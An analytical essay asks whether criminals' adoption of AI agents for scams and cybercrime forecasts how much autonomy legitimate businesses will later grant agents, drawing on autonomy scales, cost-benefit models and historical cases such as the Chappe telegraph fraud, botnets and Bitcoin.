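# Criminal Use of AI as an Early Warning of Agent Autonomy

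## What would it mean for crime to give early warning of agent autonomy?

Criminals use AI to write scam messages, imitate voices and write code for computer break-ins faster. Some have begun to use AI agents, which carry out a series of actions instead of only answering as a chatbot does. Some security researchers and forecasters think that if criminals adopt new technology before legitimate businesses do, monitoring fraud, malware and scams should show in advance how much autonomy AI agents are about to gain in ordinary work.

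The premise that criminals adopt new technology early is an old one in the security industry. The security company Trend Micro published a report on criminal AI with Europol and UNICRI (2020), the United Nations' crime research institute, and Trend Micro's Martin Roesler said in the announcement that cybercriminals had always been early adopters of the latest technology. *The war arrived on schedule*, a 2026 essay from BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, applies the premise to agents: "Criminals are rarely followers. They are early adopters." BioCatch reasons that criminals have no risk committees or procurement cycles to slow them down.

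"Criminals" here means people who break the law for profit. The term excludes government espionage units, which have state budgets and can wait years for a result, and hacktivists, who attack computer systems for political ends, though both often appear in the same news stories. A case involving a spy agency is weak evidence about what a fraud gang will do.

### AI agents and their autonomy

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But the definitions share a common core, which is that an agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. In a programming agent, for instance, the model can write commands in a fixed format, such as an order to open or change a file. A surrounding program finds and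 runs these commands, then returns the results to the model, which chooses its next command. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or somebody stops it.

Autonomy is how much of a task an agent carries out without a person deciding or approving the steps. It is different from the range of things the agent can access. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. That agent is highly autonomous despite having only one tool, while an agent that has dozens of tools but keeps asking its user for advice has little autonomy.

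Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, and to the levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators use. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user. The table applies these levels to an everyday task and lists products that Feng and colleagues placed at each level in June 2025.

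| Level | User's role | Booking a family weekend away | Example product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The parent plans the trip and searches for hotels. The agent summarises reviews on request. | Microsoft Copilot (office assistant) |
| 2 | Collaborator | Parent and agent draw up a plan together. The agent looks for trains while the parent compares hotels, and the parent can take over at any point. | OpenAI's Operator (web browsing) |
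| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the trip and does most of the work. It asks whether the family prefers the sea or the mountains. The parent can request changes but may have no way to take the controls. | Gemini Deep Research (web research) |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks the town, the train and the hotel. It comes back only for a password, or for a yes before it pays. | Devin (programming) |
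| 5 | Observer | The agent books everything. The parent can read the activity log and switch the agent off. | The AI Scientist (automated research) |

Feng and colleagues' worked example is a research report on the economic effects of generative AI. The model, the tools and the computer are the same at all five levels, and only the division of labour changes, so their scale suits a question about criminals. Other scales measure something else. One, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do every task without oversight. A system moves up that scale by becoming more capable, so the scale cannot distinguish a more capable agent from a more trusted one.

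The boundary between the top two levels is less clear than it looks in the table. Feng and colleagues worry that a bored approver will approve everything, and they note that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. A fraudster who clicks "yes" fifty times without reading has no real control over the agent. Feng and colleagues also count a supervising AI as a "user". That makes sense for system design, but here it would hide the lack of a human check on an agent that answers only to another agent.

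### Four dates that are easy to confuse

Agents "arrive" at any given task in at least four stages, though news coverage tends to speak of a single moment. Capability is what an agent can do in a test, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Availability begins when people outside the developer can get the agent by subscription, download or theft. Delegation is the user's decision to let it act without approving each step. Widespread use begins when most people who could delegate the task do so. For example, an agent might pass a test of handling refund requests in January and go on sale in April. One retailer might let it pay refunds unsupervised in October, and most retailers might do the same two years after that.

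Anthropic's figures give some idea of the gap between the first date and the third. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half of the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. The ratio between these figures means little, because METR's measures human working time and Anthropic's measures the agent's running time. The trend is better evidence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, whereas improvements in capability alone would have produced jumps when new models came out. Anthropic interprets the pattern as the result of users slowly building trust and trying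 harder tasks, along with improvements to the product. However, its user base was also changing quickly, and the longest stretches shortened again after mid-January.

Delegation also grows with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers. They had moved from approving actions to watching the agent work, so counting only approvals would make it look as if oversight had collapsed. Suppliers can also affect these figures by changing default settings. In August 2026 Anthropic made a mode with far fewer permission prompts the default on several of its subscription plans, so any rise in measured delegation after that date partly reflects the new default.

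Users can delegate tasks to an agent even if it does them badly. Feng and colleagues propose a test to find the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a set success rate. The agent first works alone, and a helper then steps in a little more each round until the agent reaches that rate. A hospital would presumably provide at least that much human involvement. Somebody sending out a million scam messages could provide less, because a botched message does the sender almost no harm. In that case, high autonomy among criminals would reflect their tolerance for failure more than the agents' ability.

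### What makes a leading indicator good

A leading indicator is a measure that regularly changes before the event one wants to forecast. A good one changes first nearly every time, and early enough for people to act. It gives few false alarms (signals that no event follows) and few misses (events that no signal preceded). Its data also have to come out quickly.

The slope of the US yield curve is a famous example. The government normally pays a higher rate of interest on long-term bonds than on short-term ones, but sometimes long-term yields fall below shorter-term yields and the curve "inverts". The most closely followed measure is the gap between ten-year and two-year bonds, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2022). A plausible mechanism is that investors who expect a slump also expect interest rates to fall, so they will accept a lower yield on a long bond. In the spring of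 2022 BMO Economics, a Canadian bank's research arm, found that a lasting inversion had preceded each of the five recessions before the pandemic by 11 to 23 months, or about 17 on average. Bond yields are also public every trading day, so the yield curve met these standards about as well as any leading indicator does.

The yield curve then failed as a predictor of recession. BMO calculated that if the inversion lasted through April 2022, history pointed to a recession by March 2024 at the latest. The gap between ten-year and two-year yields inverted in July 2022 and stayed inverted for a long time, but NBC Los Angeles reported in 2024 that the recession that should already have arrived had not. The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in November*, based on a composite of several leading indicators, had forecast a short recession for the first half of 2024. Late in 2025 that composite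 was still falling, although The Conference Board noted that the economy had grown at a rate of 4.4% in the third quarter.

Two problems with the yield curve also apply to crime. First, the number of false alarms depends on the rule for counting them. BMO found one false alarm before 2022, in 1998. The economics blog Noahpinion, looking back to the 1950s, also found one, but in 1966. They presumably differ over which inversions were deep or long enough to count. Crime has no equivalent of "an average below zero for a month", and a forecaster who can decide afterwards whether a spectacular arrest was a signal can make any record look good. Second, the sample is small. The yield curve's reputation rested on eight or nine episodes over seventy years and still misled people, and AI agents have gone through far fewer changes of any kind.

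The other difficulty is delay, which is worse for crime than for bonds. Three dates matter: when criminals start doing something (C), when outsiders learn of it (P), and when legitimate firms start doing it (F). The lead time is F − C, but the usable warning is only F − P. If a gang lets agents run unsupervised from January, firms follow in June, and a security company publishes the case in August, the lead is five months but the warning comes two months late. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports a proposal by the criminologist Benoît Dupont to track the share of underground products that sellers advertise as AI-powered. Tracking this share would shorten the delay.

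### Three claims

The idea that crime gives early warning bundles together three claims:

- Adoption: criminals start using agents earlier than legitimate users do.
- Delegation: with the same tools, criminals let agents act with fewer human checks.
- Prediction: changes in criminal use help to predict later changes elsewhere.

Any of the three claims, about early adoption, delegation and prediction, can hold while the other two fail. Suppose fraudsters use agents to make telephone calls that extract money, and clinics use them to call patients and confirm appointments. The fraudsters start in January and the clinics in June, and both have an employee approve every call. If criminals sometimes lead by a month on other tasks, sometimes lead by three years and sometimes come last, only the adoption claim is true in this case. Now suppose the clinics start first. The fraudsters join in June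 and immediately stop requiring approval, while the clinics always require it. In this second case, only the delegation claim is true.

The prediction claim could well be true on its own, though this case looks odder. Suppose the fraudsters start later than the clinics and always supervise more. Each time the fraudsters' share of unattended calls rises, say from 10% to 20%, the clinics' share rises a few months later, say from 40% to 60%. Perhaps both groups respond to the same improvements in speech software, and the fraudsters respond faster. A forecaster would then have good reason to watch the fraudsters, even though their share of unattended calls stays below the clinics'.

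Most published arguments concern adoption and assume the rest. The BioCatch essay even treats evidence of capability as evidence of adoption. It presents a 2026 assessment by INTERPOL, the international police organisation, as confirmation that criminals have moved faster than banks, but the finding it cites is that agentic systems are now *capable* of planning and executing complete fraud campaigns. That finding includes no date on which criminals overtook banks.

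Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) dispute the adoption claim in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of underground forums. They write that the market for criminal services has "little endogenous capacity for frontier technoscientific innovation". It lacks research budgets and skills, so new techniques mostly come from universities, security companies and governments. They do credit criminals with real ingenuity in applying other people's inventions and building businesses around them. So far, they and BioCatch could both be right, since an early adopter need not invent anything. But Hughes and colleagues also say that the technology criminals adapt is mature and legitimate. If so, ordinary users had it first, and the lead time is negative.

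Trend Micro's researchers have become more cautious since 2020. Team Cymru's *Cybercrime Doesn't Reinvent Itself. It Optimizes* reports that Robert McArdle, who directs Trend Micro's cybercrime research, thinks criminals hardly change even though technology changes constantly. Hilt and McArdle expect criminals to adopt a technology rapidly only when three conditions hold at the same time.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing unlike groups. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) forecasts that in the years to 2028 only some attackers will exploit the most advanced capabilities early, while most criminals will speed up tactics they already use. Among both criminals and companies, the first to try an agent will almost always be ahead of the average member of the other group. A fair test therefore compares the first criminals with the first companies, or typical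 criminals with typical companies.

### What crime might help to forecast

One might hope to forecast three things from criminal use: what agents can do, how legitimate firms use them, and how much harm criminals do with them.

Crime provides indirect evidence of what agents can do. Testers can measure capability directly while controlling the task and the amount of human help. A criminal case may show that an agent completed a task at least once, but investigators seldom know how many attempts failed or how often a person stepped in.

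Harm matters a great deal to the police, and criminal use of AI should predict it almost by definition, since the use is an earlier stage of the same crime. Predicting harm is therefore a less impressive success. Harm is also a poor measure of autonomy. INTERPOL (2026) says that AI enables 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa, but this figure does not distinguish a scammer who polishes an email with a chatbot from one who leaves an agent to run the whole fraud. Losses can also grow because more people run the same scam, even if the software works no more independently than before.

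The main test is therefore whether criminal use predicts legitimate use, in particular how far firms let agents act without approval. Criminals and firms have different incentives, so finding a regular link between their behaviour would be a real discovery. Employers, insurers and regulators would also have the most use for it. As a rough baseline, Anthropic estimated in early 2026 that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through its public API. The estimate covers a single supplier, relies on Claude to classify the actions, and misses any human review downstream.

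Legitimate use was uneven in the same data, with software engineering accounting for nearly half of those actions and no other field for more than a few percent. Criminals could therefore trail programmers by a year and still be well ahead of insurers or hospitals. To test whether crime gives early warning, a forecast has to name the sector, the task and the level of autonomy in advance. One such forecast would be that once fraud gangs commonly have agents make calls while people only observe, insurers will let agents settle small claims without approval within twelve months.

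## Why might criminals adopt agents sooner than businesses, or later?

The most general reason to expect criminals to let AI agents act unsupervised is that they avoid liability for the agents' mistakes. If a retailer's agent pays a wrong refund, the retailer loses the money, may owe the customer compensation, and may have to explain to a court or regulator why nobody was checking. Lawyers, security staff and perhaps an insurer will therefore want to examine the agent first, which can take months. A fraud gang skips this review. If its agent talks nonsense to a pensioner, the call ends. If the agent empties the wrong person's account, that person or their bank bears the loss, which economists call an externality.

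Labour is another reason criminals might adopt agents sooner. According to Trend Micro's *Wages Dominate Cybercrime Groups Operating Expenses* (2023), a typical large criminal organisation spends 80% of its operating budget on wages, and a small one 78%. Trend Micro's Jon Clay adds that the larger groups suffer from office politics, poor performers and a lack of trust. A gang cannot advertise a vacancy openly or take a dishonest employee to court. Much of the work is also dull. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes the tedious administration and maintenance behind the services that criminals rent to one another. An agent that did this work would save wages and leave fewer people who might steal from the gang or talk to the police.

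But a criminal operation can have a high wage bill and still pay low wages. Hughes and colleagues describe forms of cybercrime in which a few badly paid workers with almost no technical skill operate ready-made tools, so an agent has to be very cheap to undercut them.

### How often does an agent have to succeed?

Criminals can also put up with a great deal of failure, and a simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose an unsupervised agent succeeds with probability p. A success brings its user a gain G, a failure costs the user a loss L, and every attempt costs c to run. The average profit per attempt is pG − (1 − p)L − c, which is positive when

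p > (L + c) / (G + L).

L covers only the user's own loss, not the victim's, so freedom from liability lowers the success rate a criminal needs. All the dollar figures and success rates in this model are illustrative.

| Task | G | L | c | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam call to a stranger | $500 | $1 | $0.50 | 0.3% |
| Break-in at a company | $20,000 | $5,000 | $50 | 20.2% |
| Transfer of stolen money | $50 | $1,000 | $0.50 | 95.3% |
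| Retailer's refund | $5 | $200 | $0.50 | 97.8% |

The middle two rows also describe crimes, but these need much higher success rates than the scam. During a break-in, a clumsy action can alert the company, and the gang may lose access it has already paid for. When a gang moves stolen money, it risks funds it regards as its own, so it has to be nearly as careful as the retailer.

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, derived an equivalent condition for when it pays to attack everybody in a population. Only a share d of them are "viable", meaning that the attacker can get money out of them. If a success brings a net gain G and a failure costs C, attacking everybody pays when d > C/(G + C). This is the formula above, with C standing for L + c and the running cost already deducted from the gain. With one viable target in a hundred,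 a success has to bring a net gain of more than 99 times what a failure costs.

In Herley's version, d describes the victims rather than the attacker, and p in the scam mostly does too. Most people would hang up on even a very persuasive human swindler, so an agent that gets money from 2% of them may be handling nearly every conversation well. A failed refund, by contrast, is the agent's own mistake. The table therefore doesn't show that a fraud gang can use an agent that bungles 99% of its work.

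The retailer can adopt an agent long before it lets the agent issue refunds unchecked. Suppose a person can check each refund for $1 and catches every mistake. If the agent is right 98% of the time, it makes the retailer an average of $0.40 per refund without checks and $3.40 with them. Checking saves money until the agent's success rate passes 99.5%, when the expected loss from errors falls below $1. But with checks, the agent is already profitable at a 70% success rate, making $2 per refund if rejected cases cost nothing extra.

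In the scam, by contrast, a failure costs the gang only $1, so a $1 check can never pay for itself by preventing failures. Checking is worth the money only if it saves enough victims whom the agent was about to lose. Otherwise the gang has no reason to go through a supervised stage.

### Why a profitable agent may go unused

An agent that clears the threshold may still be less profitable than what a gang already uses. A scam agent that succeeds 2% of the time, almost seven times the rate it needs to break even, makes 0.02 × $500 − 0.98 × $1 − $0.50 = $8.52 per attempt. A human caller who succeeds 3% of the time and costs $3 per attempt makes 0.03 × $500 − 0.97 × $1 − $3 = $11.03. If both would call the same limited list of people, the gang earns more by keeping the human until the agent's success rate reaches about 2.5%.

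Trend Micro researchers Hilt and McArdle set three conditions for rapid adoption in their Three Laws of Cybercrime Adoption. The first is that criminals want an easy life, which Team Cymru quotes McArdle as calling the entire point of being a criminal. *The Rise of Agentic AI*, from ScamWatchHQ, gives another as the requirement that a new method bring a better return than the alternatives. The third is that crime changes by evolution, not revolution. The scam agent at $8.52 is easier than managing callers, but its return does not beat the alternatives.

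Hilt and McArdle predict a rapid surge in adoption, which they call a "nexus event", when established crimes are becoming less profitable and a new technology meets all three conditions. They think this moment is near because ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) succeeds less often than it did. Once a leading gang makes money from a fully agent-run operation, they expect the others to copy it quickly. But in ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'*, McArdle says the real risk is "slow, unstoppable automation" rather than a sudden explosion. Both predictions could be right if years of slow change come before the surge. However, Hilt and McArdle don't quantify how easy or profitable a method has to be, so almost any pace of adoption would fit their laws. Trend Micro also sells the defences it recommends against such attacks.

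The human caller's advantage disappears if victims are plentiful. Suppose the gang has more phone numbers than it can call and $3,000 for running costs. It can pay for 1,000 human calls and make $11,030, or for 6,000 agent calls and make $51,120. The agent can also make money on lists where a human caller would lose it. At $3 per call, a human loses money below a success rate of about 0.8%. On a list of wary people, where the human would succeed 0.6% of the time and the agent only 0.4%, the human loses about $0.99 per call and the agent makes about $0.50.

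Hilt and McArdle also see an opportunity for agents here. Scams in which criminals contact thousands of people to find a few victims used to earn little for the labour involved, but AI systems could hold millions of these conversations at once.

Herley explains the "Nigerian" emails by the same labour cost. Sending an email costs next to nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, and many correspondents never pay. A far-fetched tale of West African riches puts off everybody except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes less time. In general, a scammer should pursue a person only if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the chance of failure times the cost. A scammer who follows this rule leaves most people alone when victims are rare and hard to recognise. In Herley's model, making victims ten times rarer can reduce the number a scammer finds by a factor of a thousand.

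Cheap agents would have the opposite effect. In the same model, a tenfold fall in the cost of a failure roughly offsets a tenfold fall in the share of viable victims, so scammers would find many more people worth talking to. They could also tell more believable stories, since answering sceptics would cost them little.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails actually extract money. The Nigerian story may simply be the one beginners are able to copy, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the profit. If so, beginners might keep the old script even when conversing with victims takes little effort. The objection weakens Herley's account of the emails more than his calculation of costs and gains, which does not depend on why scammers mention Nigeria.

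### The cost of replacing a method that works

So far the model has left out the one-off cost of switching. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, study this cost for exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The attacker in their model pays a large sum once to develop an exploit and very little to keep using it. The exploit brings in less money as the owners of vulnerable machines repair the flaw. The attacker does best to keep using the old exploit until it no longer brings in enough, and then pay for a new one. The attacker waits longer when the new exploit costs more to develop, and switches sooner when each machine yields more money or when the new exploit works on many machines that the old one could not reach.

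They tested the model on records from the security company Symantec covering more than a million computers for up to three years. For about 800 days after a first attack, a later one was more likely to target the same flaw than a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% relied on the same exploit.

The main exception involved an old version of the web browser Internet Explorer, for which attackers used two exploits where the model predicts one. The second exploit's code was little more than a rearrangement of the first's, with different variable names, so it had taken almost no work to develop. Mass attackers seem to adopt new methods when the change takes little enough work.

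The data, which Allodi and colleagues collected in 2013, are old and concern attackers who target large numbers of machines. Patient groups that choose specific targets may behave differently. The delays may instead have arisen because only a handful of people could write working exploits, or because criminals struggled to find reliable suppliers. An agent that wrote exploits cheaply would shorten the delay if the obstacle was effort or skill, but it would help much less if the obstacle was finding someone to trust.

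The same reasoning applies to the scam gang. Suppose its agent improves until it succeeds on 3% of calls, as often as the human caller. The agent now makes $13.53 per call, $2.50 more than the human. If switching costs $5,000 in software, testing and lost working time, the gang has to make 2,000 calls to recover that. A large call centre might do that within days. A lone scammer with a script that works could reasonably decide not to switch.

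### Criminals as entrepreneurs

A legitimate company could borrow the $5,000 or raise it from investors, but a gang has to take it out of its profits. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) analyse cybercriminals as entrepreneurs who face most of the problems of a technology start-up. In their summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2021), they write that these entrepreneurs have to manage with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

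Their framework describes the growth of a new crime as a curve with six stages. First, preconditions have to exist, such as agents that can hold a telephone conversation. The first criminals to try it then have to overcome barriers to entry, which might include the need for technical skill or an account with an AI company. Next they look for pathways to scale, such as renting their system to other gangs. Bottlenecks slow them down, and they also need defenders to be absent or ineffective. Growth ends with saturation, for example when rival gangs compete for the same victims.

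An agent can help at one stage of a crime but not at the next. It might remove a fraud gang's need to recruit fluent callers, which is a barrier to entry, but the gang would still have to turn stolen account details into cash. Herley points out that this means recruiting and managing "mules", people who move the money. If the gang can launder the proceeds of only fifty frauds a week, an agent that produces five hundred is mostly wasted. Anderson and colleagues suggest that their framework may help predict which new crimes will succeed. It is a good checklist for this, but it does not specify how long each stage lasts, so it cannot show whether criminals will get through the stages before businesses do.

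Hughes and colleagues build on this framework and argue that criminal innovations face far harsher selection than legitimate ones. No institution protects a promising idea from predatory competitors while it matures, outside capital is unavailable, and useful knowledge spreads poorly among people who hide what they do. Police take some talented people out of crime, and well-paid legitimate technology jobs draw away more. Many experiments therefore fail before they grow, and those that survive take a long time to mature. Most criminals also have little to gain from experimenting, because they can get ready-made scripts, website templates and fraud methods cheaply or for free.

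This is compatible with BioCatch's point that criminals have no risk committees or procurement cycles. A gang can try an agent on the day it goes on sale. But it has no investors to cover its losses, so a few bad weeks can end the trial, whereas a bank can fund a disappointing pilot for years. Together, the two arguments suggest that a few criminals will experiment very early and that widespread criminal use will come late.

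Criminals also depend on suppliers who do not want them as customers. When an AI company's safeguards block a request or close an account, the cost per attempt rises or the success rate falls. The company may also keep records, and Hughes and colleagues note that chatbots give the police a way to observe users. The risk of arrest can make a profitable agent unprofitable. Suppose those records led to an arrest after one failed call in 10,000, and the gang would pay $100,000 to avoid each arrest. L would rise from $1 to $11, and the success rate needed would rise from 0.3% to about 2.25%. The agent that succeeds 2% of the time would then lose $1.28 per call instead of making $8.52.

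Criminals can avoid leaving records with an AI supplier by downloading open-weight models and running them on their own machines. But up to the end of 2025, the forum members that Hughes and colleagues studied generally found these models slower and less useful, and some distrusted any AI working without supervision.

Hughes and colleagues expect criminals to follow businesses, almost by definition, in crimes that target the agents businesses use. When businesses give agents real responsibilities, criminals gain something new to attack, such as a company's internal assistant with access to private files. Hughes and colleagues think new criminal markets are likely to emerge after businesses have made such changes. A rise in these crimes would then follow legitimate adoption, so it would not be an early warning of it.

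### Where theory expects criminals to lead

Theory supports the delegation claim most strongly of the three, but only for crimes in which a failure does the criminal little harm. Examples include sending mass scam messages, opening a romance fraud and sorting through stolen files for people to blackmail. The sorting used to take weeks of manual work, and Hilt and McArdle have automated it in a demonstration. A gang should be much more careful about negotiating a ransom, staying hidden in a company's network or moving its own money, because one mistake can cost it the whole profit. Like a bank, it has reasons to keep a person in charge of these tasks.

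The claim that criminals will adopt agents sooner than businesses has weaker support. Criminals mostly use products that legitimate companies developed, and businesses can profit from a supervised agent long before it is reliable. Criminals most plausibly lead in high-volume fraud against people whom human staff would never have contacted. Where cheap scripts or labour already do the job, criminals will probably adopt agents later than businesses.

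Theory gives the least support to the claim that criminal use predicts business use. If scam gangs begin to leave agents unsupervised, a forecaster learns that the agents succeed more often than some very low rate, such as 0.3%. The retailer in the example won't stop checking until the rate reaches 99.5%, and the models can't be used to estimate how long that improvement will take. The retailer might also stop checking for a reason that doesn't apply to criminals, such as an insurer's offer to cover the errors. Transfers of stolen money would probably be a better indicator than scam calls, because a gang that lets an agent move its own funds unsupervised must be confident that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

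## Did criminals lead with earlier technologies?

The economic arguments support a head start for criminals in only a few niches, but the popular saying is much broader. An article in the NZ Herald claims that the first commercial use of drones was to fly drugs across borders and over prison walls. It also repeats a nickname for criminals who adopt technology early, "Moore's Outlaws", after Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

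The drone claim is wrong by about twenty years. Japanese farmers were spraying rice from Yamaha's unmanned helicopters around 1990, while the first well-documented arrests for flying contraband into a prison came in the early 2010s. The article also claims that criminals hacked the mobile game Pokémon Go to lure players into dark alleys. Police in Missouri did suspect robbers of using the game in its first week in 2016, but the robbers seem to have used an ordinary feature that any player could buy, and millions of people were already playing.

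A fair test also has to include technologies that criminals ignored or adopted late. The table below covers nine cases. "First legitimate use" means the first practical, lawful use outside a laboratory. "Mass use" means routine use among people with a reason to want the technology. For criminal use, that group may be small. Most dates are approximate.

| Technology | Invented | First legitimate use | First documented criminal use | Mass legitimate use | Mass criminal use |
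|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1791 | 1794 | 1834 | 1850s (electric version) | Never |
| Bulk email | 1971 | 1970s | Mid-1990s | Late 1990s | About 2003 |
| Computing power pooled over the internet | About 1980 | 1996 | About 2000 | About 2010 (cloud) | About 2004 (botnets) |
| Bitcoin | 2008 | 2010 | 2011 | About 2017 | About 2013 |
| Encrypted messaging phones | 1990s | Early 2000s | About 2008 | 2016 | Mid-2010s |
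| Voice cloning | 2000s | 2010 | 2019 (disputed) | About 2023 | Not before 2023 |
| Face-swapped video | 2016–17 | 2019 | 2017 (often legal then) | Early 2020s | 2018 (mostly not for profit) |
| Small drones | 1980s | About 1990 | By 2013 | Mid-2010s | Late 2010s |
| Machine learning in security software and malware | 1990s | By 2007 | 2025 (experimental) | By 2018 | Not by the end of 2025 |

Legitimate users were the first to use the technology in eight of the nine cases, the exception being face-swapped video. The record is more even for mass use, which criminals reached first with pooled computing, Bitcoin and face-swapped video, and arguably with encrypted phones.

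These nine cases are not a random sample, and the dates tend to make legitimate users look earlier than criminals. Companies announce new products but criminals hide what they do, so the first *documented* crime may come well after the first crime. An undiscovered crime one or two years before the first documented one would reverse the order for Bitcoin, but not for drones or the telegraph.

### Inventing, adapting and scaling

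The saying about early adopters doesn't distinguish between inventing a technology, adapting it to a new purpose, and using it on a large scale. Criminals invented none of the nine technologies. Face-swapping comes closest to an exception, because the anonymous programmer who popularized it in 2017 was using it to make fake pornography. But the programmer built the software from free tools that companies and universities had released.

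Criminals have been better at adapting technologies than at inventing them, and they have sometimes excelled at using them on a large scale. Bulk email is an example. In 1978 a marketing manager at the computer maker DEC sent an advertisement to about 400 people on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. This was probably the first spam, and it came from a respectable company. Many swindlers took up the practice in the 1990s, and by 2003 criminals and shady advertisers were sending more than half of all email.

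The United States had no federal spam statute until the start of 2004, so some spammers who would later count as criminal pioneers were acting legally when they began. Many early makers of face-swapped videos also broke no law at first.

### Why lists of famous cases mislead

People are more likely to report and remember cases where criminals adopted a technology early. A gang using a new gadget makes a good story, but journalists rarely write about burglars who don't use it yet. Suppose criminals lead with 10 technologies out of 100. If journalists write up 80% of these cases but only 2% of the other 90, readers will see about eight stories of criminals leading and two of criminals lagging. Criminals would then seem to lead four times out of five, when the true figure is one in ten. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in how often the two kinds of case are reported would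 have a similar effect.

Fear of a new technology draws even more attention to its criminal uses. People once saw even the car as a menacing tool for criminals, according to an essay in The Conversation on the interwar "motor bandits". Most drivers were law-abiding, but their ordinary journeys to work weren't newsworthy.

### A telegraph fraud forty years late

The Blanc brothers' fraud on the French telegraph is often listed as the first cyberattack. The telegraph was then a chain of towers whose operators passed on signals by moving large wooden arms. Claude Chappe demonstrated it in 1791, and the first long line opened in 1794 and carried only government messages.

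In a piece titled *1834*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the writer Tom Standage's account of the fraud. The brothers traded government bonds in Bordeaux, where news of the Paris market took several days to arrive by mail coach. They bribed the telegraph operator in Tours to insert an extra character into routine government messages, followed by the signal for "ignore the last character". The extra character showed which way the market had moved. Clerks at the end of the line left it out when they wrote down the message, but an accomplice near Bordeaux could see it by watching the telegraph tower through a telescope.

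According to Standage's *The crooked timber of humanity*, the scheme came to light only in 1836, when the operator fell ill and revealed it to a friend who he hoped would take his place. The court could not convict the brothers because no law covered the misuse of a data network.

The Blancs used the telegraph forty years after the French state began using it and seventeen years before other French traders could lawfully send telegrams, in 1851. Whether criminals led therefore depends on whom they are compared with. Sending market prices became one of the telegraph's main commercial uses, so a forecaster who had followed the trial could have guessed what traders would one day pay for. The forecaster could not have learned from the trial when this would happen, because the timing depended on an electrical invention and a change in the law.

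### Botnets before the cloud

A botnet is a large group of computers that somebody has secretly taken over and controls remotely. Criminals were renting out botnets before companies offered cloud computing, a similar service in which customers rent a company's machines by the hour. By 2004 a young Californian, who later pleaded guilty, was selling access to thousands of hijacked computers to people who wanted to send spam or knock websites offline. Amazon opened EC2, its computer rental service, in August 2006.

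That gives a lead time of about two years, but only with a narrow definition. Businesses had rented time on shared mainframe computers since the 1960s. Researchers at Xerox were spreading work across idle machines in their laboratory around 1980, and in 1996 volunteers began pooling home computers over the internet to search for prime numbers. Criminals were early only in renting out very large numbers of scattered machines, which they could do cheaply because they had hijacked the machines, while Amazon had to buy its own.

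The botnet business also borrowed its commercial model from legitimate software firms. Hughes and colleagues write that criminal tools in this period were hard to use, so a second market grew up in helping customers run them. Sellers then found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together as a service. Firms such as Salesforce were already renting out programs over the web by 2000.

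### Products that hide their users

Bitcoin is the best example of criminals leading the large-scale adoption of a technology. Its design appeared in 2008, and the currency started in January 2009. In 2010 a programmer in Florida bought two pizzas with it. Silk Road, an online market that sold mainly illegal drugs, opened in February 2011 and gave thousands of people their first practical reason to own bitcoins.

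Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, estimated how much bitcoin use was illegal. Bitcoin's public ledger identifies people only by strings of characters, so the researchers started with users they knew to be involved in crime, mainly because the authorities had seized their bitcoins. One method used the pattern of payments to divide the network into a legal and an illegal community. Another identified illegal users by traits they shared with the known criminals, such as efforts to conceal their trades. The researchers attributed 26% of users, 46% of transactions and 23% of the dollar value to illegal activity, which they put at about $76 billion a year.

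These estimates are based on behaviour, so they could count a law-abiding user who cared a lot about privacy as a criminal. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, gives far lower figures, with the illegal share of all cryptocurrency transactions by value below 1% in every year since 2020. Its figures are minimums because it counts only the addresses it has linked to crime. They also cover a later market with many more investors and traders. The gap between the two estimates is therefore not a reliable measure of how far the illegal share has fallen, though it has clearly fallen a long way.

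The illegal share was already falling in Foley and colleagues' data. It declined from 2016 until the data ended in April 2017, while the amount of illegal activity kept growing. They say the share fell because public interest in Bitcoin brought in many legal users and because some criminals probably moved to newer currencies, such as Monero, that hide payments better. A forecaster who tracked only the share would have thought that criminals were losing interest in Bitcoin.

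Criminals were using Bitcoin several years before Bitcoin futures began trading on the big Chicago exchanges in December 2017. But Foley and colleagues found that illegal users mostly treated Bitcoin as a way to pay, while some legal users treated it as an investment. Anyone who forecast from Silk Road that shoppers would soon pay for groceries in bitcoins would have been wrong. Criminal use of Liberty Reserve, a private online currency founded in 2006, was a false alarm. It was very popular with criminals, but ordinary shoppers had never taken it up when US prosecutors shut it down in 2013.

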